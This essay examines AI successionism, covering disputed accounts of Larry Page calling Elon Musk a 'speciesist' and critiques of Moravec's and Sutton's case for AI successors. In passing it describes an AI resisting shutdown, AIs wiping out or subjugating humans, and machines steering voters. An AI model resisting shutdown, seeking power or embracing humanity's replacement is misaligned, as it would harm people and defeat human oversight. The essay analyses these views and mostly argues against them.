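# Technologists who welcome AI successors, and what critics infer from them about AI safety

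## What AI successionism is and how it enters arguments about AI safety

AI successionism is the view that artificial intelligence should replace humanity as the leading form of life, or that this would be acceptable, even if humans died out. Its adherents include Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who received the Turing Award in 2025. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* (2024) recounts his argument that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it. When the author David A. Price later asked him about a future in which AIs decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied that there was nothing sacred about human DNA, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Price calls people who think this way "cheerful apocalyptics."

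Writers define AI successionism slightly differently. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes successionists as people who see AI as humanity's "rightful heir" and think it wrong to restrain AI or even to give it human values. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit applies the term to any ideology that presents humanity's replacement by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable rather than as a catastrophe. Both definitions exclude people who expect machines to take over and dread it.

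Critics of AI safety cite statements like Sutton's as evidence about AI safety. Their argument relies on terms that developed in a few overlapping communities, and several of these terms have more than one meaning.

### AI safety and alignment

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that originated in a 2023 summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and loss of control over AI. The systemic risks are effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Much of this has little to do with whether AI should be humanity's successor.

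The dispute over successionism mostly concerns people who worry about the most serious items on that list. In this narrower sense, an AI safety advocate is someone who works or campaigns to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, including human extinction.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers or users intend. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* treats matching machine objectives to human values as the central challenge of advanced AI. Brennan explains in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* why a mismatch could be so dangerous. When an ordinary program malfunctions, its owners switch it off and debug it, but a very powerful system with the wrong goals would aim to stay on, and might drive humans extinct to make sure nobody could switch it off.

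The definition of alignment does not specify what a system's makers or users should want. An aligned system might keep people healthy and otherwise leave them alone, or it might equally help them turn into something quite different if they asked it to. Some of the critics' suspicion of AI safety starts from this omission.

Loss of control is a wider idea than extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) follows Bengio and colleagues in defining it as a situation where one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The paper notes that even if regaining control is impossible, humanity might survive in a dystopia or at the margins of its own civilisation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that AI could also disrupt human affairs so badly that people lost control without any AI gaining it.

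### Transhumanism, longtermism and the TESCREAL label

Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to radically change human bodies and minds. Brennan's examples are indefinitely long lives, new senses such as echolocation, and mathematical skill to rival John von Neumann's. A posthuman is a being that descends from humans, or that humans have made, with capacities far beyond theirs. The word therefore covers both a greatly enhanced person and a machine that was never a person, and writers who have only one of these in mind cause a good deal of confusion.

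A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and may have experiences that matter morally. It could be an AI or an upload, which is a mind copied from a human brain. No one has made an upload yet, but the idea has supporters among people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that uploads might one day help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", though he added that they carry risks.

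Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists pay special attention to existential risks, which Brennan defines as risks of human extinction or of a greatly curtailed future, such as a permanent dystopia. They think extinction would be terrible because it would kill people and also prevent future generations from existing.

The meaning of "human extinction" depends on who counts as human. The longtermist philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and also for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, whether biological or not. If such descendants replaced every member of the present species, humanity in Greaves and MacAskill's sense would still exist. Two people who both say they oppose human extinction can therefore disagree about that case.

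TESCREAL is an acronym for seven ideologies that the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres treat as one bundle. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, dates the coinage to 2023. The letters stand for:

- **Transhumanism**, as above.
- **Extropianism**, which favours settling space and creating, or becoming, many kinds of posthuman mind.
- **Singularitarianism**, the belief that humans will build a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future.
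- **Cosmism**, which Brennan regards as nearly a synonym of extropianism.
- **Rationalism**, here the community that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning and decisions.
- **Effective altruism**, a community that uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- **Longtermism**, as above.

Critics use the label to accuse as well as to describe. In their 2024 paper on the TESCREAL bundle of seven beliefs, Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build human-level AI to twentieth-century eugenics, and write that the movement behind it uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Brennan replies that Torres, once a longtermist, writes as though anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all.

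Torres also uses a broader term than successionism, "pro-extinctionism", for views on which humanity's disappearance would be good, including its replacement by posthumans. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) criticizes journalists who write only about AI successionists for missing a second group, who reject rule by alien machines but want a posthuman species descended from present people to take over.

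### Speciesism

Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. The word comes from arguments about the treatment of animals, where people use it to say that indifference to a pig's pain is morally comparable to racism. In debates about AI, people extend it to unequal treatment of biological and digital life. If a digital mind could suffer exactly as a person does, discounting its suffering because it runs on silicon would be the same kind of mistake. The opposite principle is impartial concern, which means giving equal interests equal weight, whoever or whatever has them.

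Kulveit thinks the extension can do harm. He argues that "Don't be speciesist" is one of the slogans that help successionism spread, because it makes defending humanity look like bigotry against digital minds. But he also calls it unsound to flatly deny that AI could matter morally.

### Four outcomes that the debate runs together

Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports that some AI industry leaders are comfortable with humanity being "subjugated, replaced, or wiped out". These outcomes differ, since a subjugated humanity is still alive. The physicist Max Tegmark distinguishes twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0*, and Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarizes each in a sentence or two. Most of the examples below come from these twelve scenarios.

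**AI replaces humans.** AI systems survive and biological humans do not. In Tegmark's "Descendants" scenario, the AIs give people a graceful exit, and people view them as parents view a gifted child. In "Conquerors", the AIs decide that humans are a nuisance or a waste of resources and get rid of them by a method humans do not understand. Both scenarios end with AIs and no humans, but a person could welcome the first while working hard to prevent the second.

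**Humans turn into posthumans.** In this scenario, there is continuity between today's people and whatever comes later. Torres cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that people will survive superintelligence only if they merge with machines, and who signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised after death. Torres contrasts this with AI that displaces humans like an invasive species on an island.

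Replacement means a world with posthumans and no biological humans. Transforming humans into posthumans leads to replacement only if nobody remains in the old form. Torres therefore distinguishes a "replacement view" from a "coexistence view", whose holders want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary people. Torres doubts that this coexistence would last.

**Humans live on under AI control.** In Tegmark's "Benevolent Dictator" scenario, everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. In "Zookeeper", the AI keeps some humans around, and they lament their fate. Life is much worse in the second scenario, but people don't decide where civilisation goes in either.

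Handover means deliberately giving AI lasting control over civilisation while humans go on living. It became openly disputed in 2026. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected such a future. He said he would prefer a different outcome, but that handover was much better than the outcome he feared most, in which everyone might die.

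AI succession could also happen gradually, without people choosing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed tolerably in line with human interests because they have so far needed human participation. That need shrinks as AI becomes the more competitive worker and decision-maker. Companies that profit from the change can then use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion in its favour, which makes it harder for people to protect their economic position through politics. None of this requires an AI to plot against anyone, but the paper still calls the outcome an existential catastrophe because humanity's loss of influence would be permanent.

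**Humans and digital minds coexist, with humans in charge.** For example, a human parliament might give digital minds legal protection against cruelty but keep the last word on the laws. None of Tegmark's scenarios fits exactly. In "Libertarian Utopia", humans, uploads and superintelligences live in peace under property rights, but nothing guarantees that humans stay in charge. In "Enslaved God", humans are in charge, but they confine a superintelligence and put it to work. The name suggests the moral problem this would pose if the machine had experiences of its own. That problem does not arise for people who regard AI purely as equipment. Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, told Vox that he wants AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing".

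People rarely use one of these labels in their public statements. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. That is a natural reading of the metaphor, since a bootloader has no further work once the system is running. But the post does not mention what would happen to humans, who might die out, merge with the machines or stay on Earth.

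### Two complaints against AI safety

Critics argue that leading technologists welcome AI successors and share a worldview with the AI safety field, in which posthumans and digital minds populate a vast future. The critics conclude that the field's real aim is to get the right successors rather than to defend humanity.

The opposite complaint is that people in AI safety care too much about humans. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly made this complaint when he called Musk a "speciesist".

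Whether the critics are right affects how the public understands warnings about AI. If they are wrong, "AI safety" is a defence of people now alive, and voters with no opinion about digital minds have good reason to support it. Those voters might want nothing to do with it if it is instead one faction's plan for what should come after people now alive, as the critics claim.

When Scott Alexander, a prominent writer in the rationalist community, argued in October 2026 against a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI, the commentator Will Solfiac said he was shocked at "how many AI safety people actually prefer human disempowerment". In a podcast interview that Qureshi summarised for the Effective Altruism Forum, the guest worried that safety policy is hard to advance while prominent people cannot agree that humans should stay in control. The guest also observed that very few people have the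 skill to build the most advanced systems, so their private beliefs about humanity's future could affect everyone else.

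## Larry Page's "speciesist" remark and its sources

Writers who warn about AI successionism often mention an argument in which Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for putting humans first. Landymore, for instance, lists Page as a possible supporter of AI succession because of what he said during the argument. Several people have described it, but their accounts differ on when it happened and what Page said about human extinction.

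### Accounts of the argument

Max Tegmark, who was there, gives the earliest of these accounts in *Life 3.0* (2017). He dates the argument to 18 July 2015, at a party that Musk and his then-wife gave in Napa Valley. Over dinner, Page told Tegmark that whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. Later that night, after cocktails, Page and Musk argued into the early hours while a growing circle of guests listened.

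According to Tegmark, Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds be free instead of stopping or enslaving them. Page also thought that life ought to spread through the galaxy and could only do so in digital form. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused Musk of being "specieist".

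Tegmark puts only the word "speciesist" in quotation marks. The rest, published two years after the party, is his own summary of a position he calls "digital utopianism". Landymore puts Tegmark's phrase about the "natural and desirable next step" in quotation marks after "he argued that", which makes it look like Page's own wording.

Tegmark had ties to Musk. He had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aimed to make AI safety research mainstream, and six months before the party Musk had pledged to fund its research programme. Musk also endorsed *Life 3.0*, according to Penguin Random House's page for the book. But Tegmark writes warmly about Page, whose case he calls eloquent, and he published the book before Musk left OpenAI and long before Musk sued it. Apart from Musk, he is the only guest who has described the argument under his own name in any of these accounts.

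Musk told the story to Tucker Carlson on Fox News in April 2023. He was a first-hand source, but he also used the interview to promote TruthGPT, a chatbot he was building to compete with OpenAI's. Futurism quotes him as saying that Page seemed to want "basically a digital god, if you will", as soon as possible. Musk said that when he asked how they would make sure humanity was okay, Page called him a speciesist. He said these talks took place at Page's house in Palo Alto, where he used to stay, but gave no date. He also said there had been witnesses but didn't name any.

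The phrase "if you will" suggests that "digital god" was Musk's own description, but other people soon attributed it to Page. According to a tweet that Futurism reproduced, Page told Musk that he wanted to build a "Digital God". Thier (2023) wrote in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* that Page hoped to become one. Musk accepted the insult, saying "I'm fully a specist" that April, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*.

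Walter Isaacson published a fuller version that September in his biography of Musk, though he doesn't claim to have been present. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract adapted for Time, places the argument at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. In this account, Musk warned that without safeguards AI systems might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence, or even consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk replied that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thought this was sentimental nonsense and saw no reason why a machine's consciousness would be worth less. He called Musk a "specist", and Musk answered that yes, he was pro-human.

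Isaacson doesn't name a source for the scene. He quotes Musk's replies directly but paraphrases everything Page said except the insult. Musk is the most likely source, since he talked to Isaacson at length for the book.

In December 2023, the New York Times article *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) again dated the argument to 2015. The four reporters interviewed more than 80 people, including two unnamed guests from the party, which they describe as a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday. Page, who had a vocal cord ailment, spoke in a whisper beside a fire pit. He said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that if so, the machines would destroy humanity. Page insisted that people should pursue his utopia, and finally called Musk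 a "specieist".

Tegmark may have been one of the two guests, so the Times report isn't necessarily independent of his book. But his description of the party doesn't mention merging or competition, so the reporters must have relied on something besides the book.

### Musk's lawsuit and testimony

Musk sued OpenAI and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in February 2024, accusing them of abandoning the company's nonprofit mission. In the complaint, *Musk v. Altman* (2024), his lawyers retold the quarrel and dated it to 2013. They almost certainly copied the account from Isaacson, because their wording matches his, including a stray hyphen before the word "systems" that also appears in Time's extract.

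The lawyers put Isaacson's paraphrases inside quotation marks, as though Musk and Page had spoken those exact words, and left out Page's question about conscious machines. In Isaacson's version, Page says that machines surpassing humans would be the next stage of evolution. The omission makes him sound much more callous, because in the complaint he gives the same answer to a warning that machines might make humans extinct.

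Musk began testifying in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk now dated the conversation to 2015. Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* describes him as monotone for most of the day and most animated when he talked about Page. Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) gives the harshest version of the exchange. Musk testified that he had asked, "What if AI wipes out all humans?" and that Page had replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived.

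Tegmark remembered Page answering much the same worry differently, by saying that the outcome was almost certain to be good. That is optimism that AI won't destroy humanity, not successionism, the belief that it would be fine if it did. Only Musk and his lawyers attribute successionism to Page.

Musk gave his account under oath, and Page wasn't a defendant, so Musk had no direct need to discredit him. But the story supported Musk's case that he had founded OpenAI to benefit humanity. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged on the stand that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit. OpenAI's lawyer attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes". KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict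 doesn't settle what Page said, because the case was about OpenAI's conduct.

None of these accounts includes Page's version. Futurism asked Google for comment in 2023, and its article reports no reply. Page may remember the evening differently, or he may stand by the remarks attributed to him.

### Whether the quarrel led to OpenAI

Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist. He said he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and concluded that it was an open-source nonprofit. His account can be true only if Page made the remark before OpenAI was founded.

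The evidence for 2015 is much better. Tegmark was present and gives the exact day, the Times reporters spoke to two guests, and Musk said 2015 in court. Rivlin (2025), in *AI Valley*, a book about the AI industry, also places a bitter argument between Musk and Page in the summer of 2015. Isaacson is the only independent source for 2013, since Musk's lawyers seem to have taken the date from him. The two men may have argued more than once, though. Isaacson writes that Musk raised the dangers of AI almost obsessively in late-night talks with Page, so Page could have used the word several times.

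If Page first used the word "speciesist" at the 2015 party, the remark came too late to inspire OpenAI. Musk's own complaint quotes an email of 25 May 2015 in which Altman suggested a nonprofit-owned "Manhattan Project" for AI, because it would be good for someone other than Google to develop AI first. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. On 24 June Altman sent a detailed proposal for a lab, and Musk answered, "Agree on all," more than three weeks before the party.

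These emails also conflict with Musk's testimony to the jury that he "came up with the idea" for OpenAI. According to his own complaint, Altman had the idea and Musk chose the name.

The quarrel could still have strengthened Musk's resolve. Metz and colleagues report that he called the insult "the last straw". A few weeks after the party, he had dinner with Altman and several researchers, which led to OpenAI's creation late that year. Musk did not promise Brockman funding until November.

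Musk distrusted Page's attitude to AI before the party. At the end of 2013 he tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, then one of the most advanced AI companies, and told its co-founder Demis Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". In other interviews he has given broader reasons for backing OpenAI. He told Carlson that he had talked to Page about AI safety late at night and felt that Page wasn't taking it seriously enough. In July 2026 he said that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's dominance, but had unintentionally sped up the race he hoped to slow down, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

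Accounts also differ on how the friendship ended. Metz and colleagues write that the men stopped speaking soon after the party. Musk testified that Page broke off contact because Musk had recruited Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher, to OpenAI. If that is right, the argument about humanity's future may have had little to do with the break.

### Which of Page's claims are successionist

The various accounts attribute several claims to Page, and most of them are compatible with wanting humans to survive.

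The claim that digital life is the desirable next step in cosmic evolution is successionist if it means that digital minds should take over from humans as the leading form of life. That is the natural reading, especially since Page also wanted people to let digital minds be free, which rules out humans keeping control of them. But a next step in evolution needn't eliminate the previous one. In Tegmark's scheme, bacteria belong to the first stage of life and humans to the second, and bacteria are still abundant.

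The prediction that humans will merge with machines is closer to transhumanism, and merging would lead to replacement only if everybody did it. Musk has a similar hope. He told the court that the goal of his brain-chip company, Neuralink, was "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis".

Page apparently predicted with enthusiasm that many kinds of intelligence will compete and the best will win. His enthusiasm brings the prediction closer to successionism than if he had made it with dread, because it suggests he would accept the result whoever won. How close depends on what he meant by "best". He might have meant the minds most effective at gaining resources, whatever they do to everyone else, or he might have assumed that the winners would be morally better than humans and would treat humans well. Either way, if people had merged with machines by then, some of the winners would be partly human.

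The insult expresses the view that preferring humans to digital minds is a prejudice. Whether or not that view is right, it differs from successionism, just as someone who thinks it is a prejudice to ignore the suffering of pigs does not usually want pigs to run the world. The view does remove one objection to AI successors, which is that they wouldn't be human.

It is also unclear whether Page thought AI successors would need to be conscious. In Isaacson's version, Page argues that machine consciousness would be as valuable as human consciousness, which implies that consciousness is what matters. But Tegmark remembers him calling machine consciousness a red herring. If Page meant that it was irrelevant whether machines had experiences, he was prepared to welcome a future that might contain no conscious beings. He may also have meant only that the question distracted from more practical ones.

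The remaining claim is that Page thought human extinction would be fine so long as AI survived, which is successionism in its full form. The evidence for this is Musk's testimony. Page's public remarks from the same period point mildly the other way. In 2014, as Thier recounts, he praised Musk for wanting to go to Mars "to back up humanity" and called that "a worthy goal". That praise is hard to reconcile with indifference to whether humans survive, although it was about a friend's rocket company and isn't a considered position on AI.

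### What the remark can prove

Page very probably called Musk a speciesist. Tegmark heard him, and Musk has described the remark consistently. Page probably also looked forward, in 2015, to a future led by digital minds, though the evidence for this is mainly Tegmark's account. That was a significant view for the head of Google to hold, even if he only expressed it at a party. These accounts don't show what Page believes now, or how many of his colleagues agreed with him.

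The story is poor evidence against AI safety, because Page was arguing against it. Musk was asking for safeguards and had already funded safety research. Tegmark writes that Page's main concerns were that "AI paranoia" would delay the digital utopia and that the military might take over AI. Page also seemed outnumbered among the guests. Critics who want to link his views to the AI safety field need other evidence, perhaps beliefs that both sides held.

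Musk is an awkward champion for AI safety, though. The judge found it "ironic" that he was building an AI company despite the risks he described, and an OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety. Musk also doesn't seem to expect humans to stay in control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he compared advanced AI to a very smart child, whom parents can teach good values but can't control once it grows up. *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* (Novak, 2026) reports that in October 2026, the month of his "biological bootloader" post, he was talking about AI when he objected to cruelty towards anything that "believes it is experiencing pain".

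## Moravec's and Sutton's arguments for AI successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Richard Sutton are two of the best-known AI researchers who have argued for AI successors under their own names. Larry Page's views on digital life, by contrast, are public only through other people's recollections. Moravec and Sutton both expect machines to overtake humans whatever anyone does, and both think of the machines as humanity's children. They disagree about control. Moravec wanted robots to serve people under strict laws while people enjoyed a long retirement, but Sutton thinks it would be wrong to keep powerful AIs in that position.

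### Moravec's "mind children"

Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) argues that humans depend on inheriting both genes, which change slowly, and culture, which they store in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture has changed faster and faster since movable type, but it still needs human bodies to carry it on. Moravec expected that need to end once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves. Culture would then pass from each generation of machines to the next without any people, and human DNA would have "lost the evolutionary race".

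Moravec bluntly described a future in which cultural change has swept humanity away and its "own artificial progeny" have taken its place.

*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) argues that machines will overtake humans because biology improves too slowly. Moravec estimated that imitating a whole human brain would take ten trillion calculations per second, and he expected computers to reach that speed in less than fifty years. He forecast robots with the abilities of reptiles between 2000 and 2010, and robots that reason like humans between 2030 and 2040. After that, he expected machines to design their own successors at a pace that neither human learning nor evolution could match.

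But speed alone shows only that culture could continue without people, not why they would disappear. Horses lost most of their work to engines a century ago, and they still exist, though in far smaller numbers, because people like having them around. Whether humans would survive losing their usefulness depends on what goals the machines have and who controls the machines.

Moravec was calm about the outcome because he valued minds and what they have learned much more than bodies. In *Mind Children*, he lamented that a person's genes usually survive in relatives, while too much of what the person has learned dies with them. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his summary of *Robot* (1998), he wrote that intelligent machines "could displace us from existence". This alarmed him less than it did many others, because he considered the machines "ourselves in more potent form". He thought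 people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute." Kirkus Reviews (1998) reported that he was content for robots to carry humanity's heritage into the wider universe.

Moravec also treated the difference between replacing humans and transforming them as a matter of perspective. In the 1993 essay, he wrote that humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or turned itself into something new. Daniel Faggella now uses the phrase "a worthy successor" for his own version of successionism. The choice of words may matter little to someone whose mind a machine has copied, but it matters a great deal to someone who stays in a human body and has a successor only in the sense that humanity as a whole has one.

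### The retirement of the human race

Moravec did plan for people who stayed human. In the 1993 essay, robots take over almost all work. He saw that the owners of robot companies could end up with all the money and with warehouses full of goods that nobody else could afford. He expected voters to prevent this by taxing the companies to fund pensions, and gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth until most people lived on the proceeds. He called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". His model was the Gulf oil states, where foreign workers do much of the labour and most citizens, he thought, seem happy simply to live their lives.

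Moravec's scheme needs firm control over the robots, which would have no vote. He expected "few qualms" about keeping even very superior machines in bondage, because engineers could build them to enjoy it. Robot companies would have human rights and antitrust law built into their motives, rather like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. Law-abiding companies would have to join forces against any that went rogue. People could turn themselves into powerful machines, but they would lose their vote, their income and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money to set up a home in space.

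Moravec describes a coexistence in which humans formally govern the Earth and posthumans live elsewhere, but he didn't expect it to last. In his preview of *Robot*, "tame" superintelligences protect and support people "for a while", and people have a comfortable retirement before they "fade away". He doesn't propose killing anyone, and he says the arrangement would need advance planning and diligent maintenance.

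Moravec expected robot companies competing for customers to model human psychology in great detail and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". This prediction exposes a weak point in his argument. The vote is one of the few advantages his pensioners have left, and machines that can steer people that easily can probably influence how they vote. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and his colleagues, describes a similar danger.

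### Minsky and de Garis

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected people to turn themselves into machines by replacing their organs, and eventually every part of their brains, with artificial ones. On whether machines would then replace us, he thought it made little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them". Borrowing Moravec's image, he concluded that robots will inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children." He mainly envisioned existing people transforming themselves in the hope of living much longer, so he wasn't arguing for letting unrelated machines push people aside. He also warned that people must keep control of anything able to reproduce itself, including themselves.

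Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born computer scientist, predicts that a war over whether to build AI successors will kill billions of people. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he divides people into "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines that he calls artilects, and "Terrans", who would fight to stop them because the machines might exterminate humanity. De Garis has sided with the Cosmists, though he doesn't promise that artilects would look after anyone. If he is right about the war, succession will be far from a smooth evolutionary step, because many people will try to prevent it.

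### Sutton's four premises

Sutton has talked publicly about AI successors for more than a decade. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes a 2015 talk in which he imagined that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone. He then asked whether it was so bad that humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In July 2023 he gave a keynote called "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and urged people not to resist succession. Jacobin also reports that he said that month that AI "could displace us from existence", but he was probably quoting Moravec, whose preview of *Robot* contains those words.

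He set out his reasoning more fully in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
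4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, but he allows that the successors could be "augmented humans" rather than AIs. He also told Patel that some of the possible outcomes would be bad. If his argument is sound, minds much more intelligent than today's humans will end up with most of the power, but the argument doesn't establish that those minds will be machines, that humans will die out, or when any of this will happen.

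Patel accepted all four steps. People who work on AI safety worry about superintelligence because they think someone may build it, so they have little reason to dispute the two predictions about research. The other two steps are more doubtful.

Humanity is disunited, but governments have sometimes restrained a technology together, as when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be much harder to restrain, because far more money and military power depend on it. These obstacles make succession hard to prevent, but they don't make it inevitable. Sutton has come close to conceding this. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, describes a 2023 conference session at which Sutton discussed these ideas with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. They agreed, among other things, that technological progress can look inevitable, but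 that history is full of unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can matter.

The claim that intelligence brings power is true of humans in relation to other animals. It is much less true within human societies, where the most intelligent people seldom rule and power also depends on numbers, money, loyalty and law. Sutton himself told Patel that most people have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or nation states, and he didn't attribute this to their being less intelligent. If AIs come to exceed humans by as much as humans exceed other animals, the comparison between species will be the better guide. Even then, "over time" doesn't specify how long AIs would take to gain power. Moravec's pensioners keep power over far more intelligent machines, at least for a while. Someone could also believe that superior minds will inherit the galaxy in a million years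 and still want to stop anyone from building them this century.

### The age of design

Sutton places AI succession in a history of the universe with four stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to things that it designs. He calls plants, animals and humans "replicators" because they can make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. He says designed minds will be different because their makers will understand them, and can therefore change them in new ways and at different speeds. AIs might then design other AIs until replication is no longer involved.

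Present-day AI doesn't fit this scheme well. Engineers choose a neural network's structure and training method, and they can copy the trained network perfectly, but they can't fully explain what it has learned. By Sutton's definition, that makes the network rather like a replicator.

The methods Sutton prefers have the same problem. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* is a 2026 interview about Oak Lab, the company Sutton founded with Javed, his former student. In it, Sutton describes an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps adding new units with random settings to a network. Training then tests which ones are useful. Sutton calls this "generate and test", and it has much in common with variation and natural selection. He also says that no one can specify the right abstractions for an agent in advance, because they depend on the agent's world.

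He could reply that designers, unlike parents, will understand how such a machine learns, even if they don't know everything it has learned. But people deciding whether to trust a machine with power need to know what it has learned, especially about how to treat them.

### From "inevitable" to "should be embraced"

So far, the argument is only a prediction. Sutton adds a recommendation in one sentence of the abstract for his talk *The future of AI* (2026). The sentence presents AI as an inevitable stage in cosmic history, "in which case it should be embraced" bravely and proudly.

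The argument relies on "in which case" to get from the prediction that succession is inevitable to the advice to embrace it. Every person now alive will die, but it doesn't follow that they should embrace death or hurry it along. Sensible people put death off, prepare for it and try to make it less painful, and they could treat succession the same way. The advice not to resist is also puzzling if nothing can prevent succession, because resistance would then fail and do little to harm the successors' prospects. The advice is important only if resistance could change something, such as when succession happens or what kind of successor takes over. In that case people need to know which versions would be good, and they can't learn that from the claim that succession is inevitable.

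Sutton has other reasons for welcoming AI, and his recommendation really depends on those.

Sutton told Patel that people have been trying to understand themselves for thousands of years, and that working out what intelligence is would be a great success for science and the humanities. He is right about that, but people can be proud of a discovery without supporting every use of it, just as a physicist can admire the discovery of nuclear fission and still want no one to drop a nuclear bomb.

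He also asked listeners to set aside being human and take "the point of view of the universe", from which the arrival of designed minds is a major transition. But the universe has no preferences about its stages, and a later stage isn't better just because it is later. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the same phrase a more demanding meaning. He thought that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than another's. In that sense, taking the universe's point of view means counting an AI's interests, if it has any, but also counting in full the interests of everyone the AI might displace.

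Another reason is that Sutton thinks the present world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel replied that a Russian in the 1900s might have been right to want the tsar gone, but should still have asked what kind of change was proposed before supporting it. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but warned against feeling entitled to have things always go humans' way because humans were here first. He said it was "kind of aggressive" for anyone to insist that the future evolve as they want, because people want different futures and will come into conflict.

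That objection applies at least as strongly to people who build successors, because a company that creates a superintelligence is choosing a future for billions of people who never asked for it. Wanting one's grandchildren to be able to go on living is a modest demand by comparison.

Later in the conversation, Sutton conceded that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, and called this "a very important point". But succession is voluntary only if people can refuse it, and they can't if it is truly inevitable. Sutton could reply that individuals might still choose how to live in a world led by AIs, but this would rule out the harsher outcomes he has said he could accept, because people wouldn't choose to be wiped out by machines.

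Sutton's confidence also varies with the occasion. In the Patel interview, he accepted that succession could go badly. But NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, which covers a talk in Singapore, reports that he believes creating superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good" for the world, though he thought it would take several decades. If true, the stronger claim would justify embracing succession, but nothing in the four steps of his argument supports it.

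### Machines as children

Moravec predicts that machines will succeed humans, and he argues that people should make way for them because the machines are their progeny. Sutton compares AIs to children more tentatively. He told Patel that people can choose to see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as strangers and be horrified, and he found it odd that such a strong feeling could be a matter of choice.

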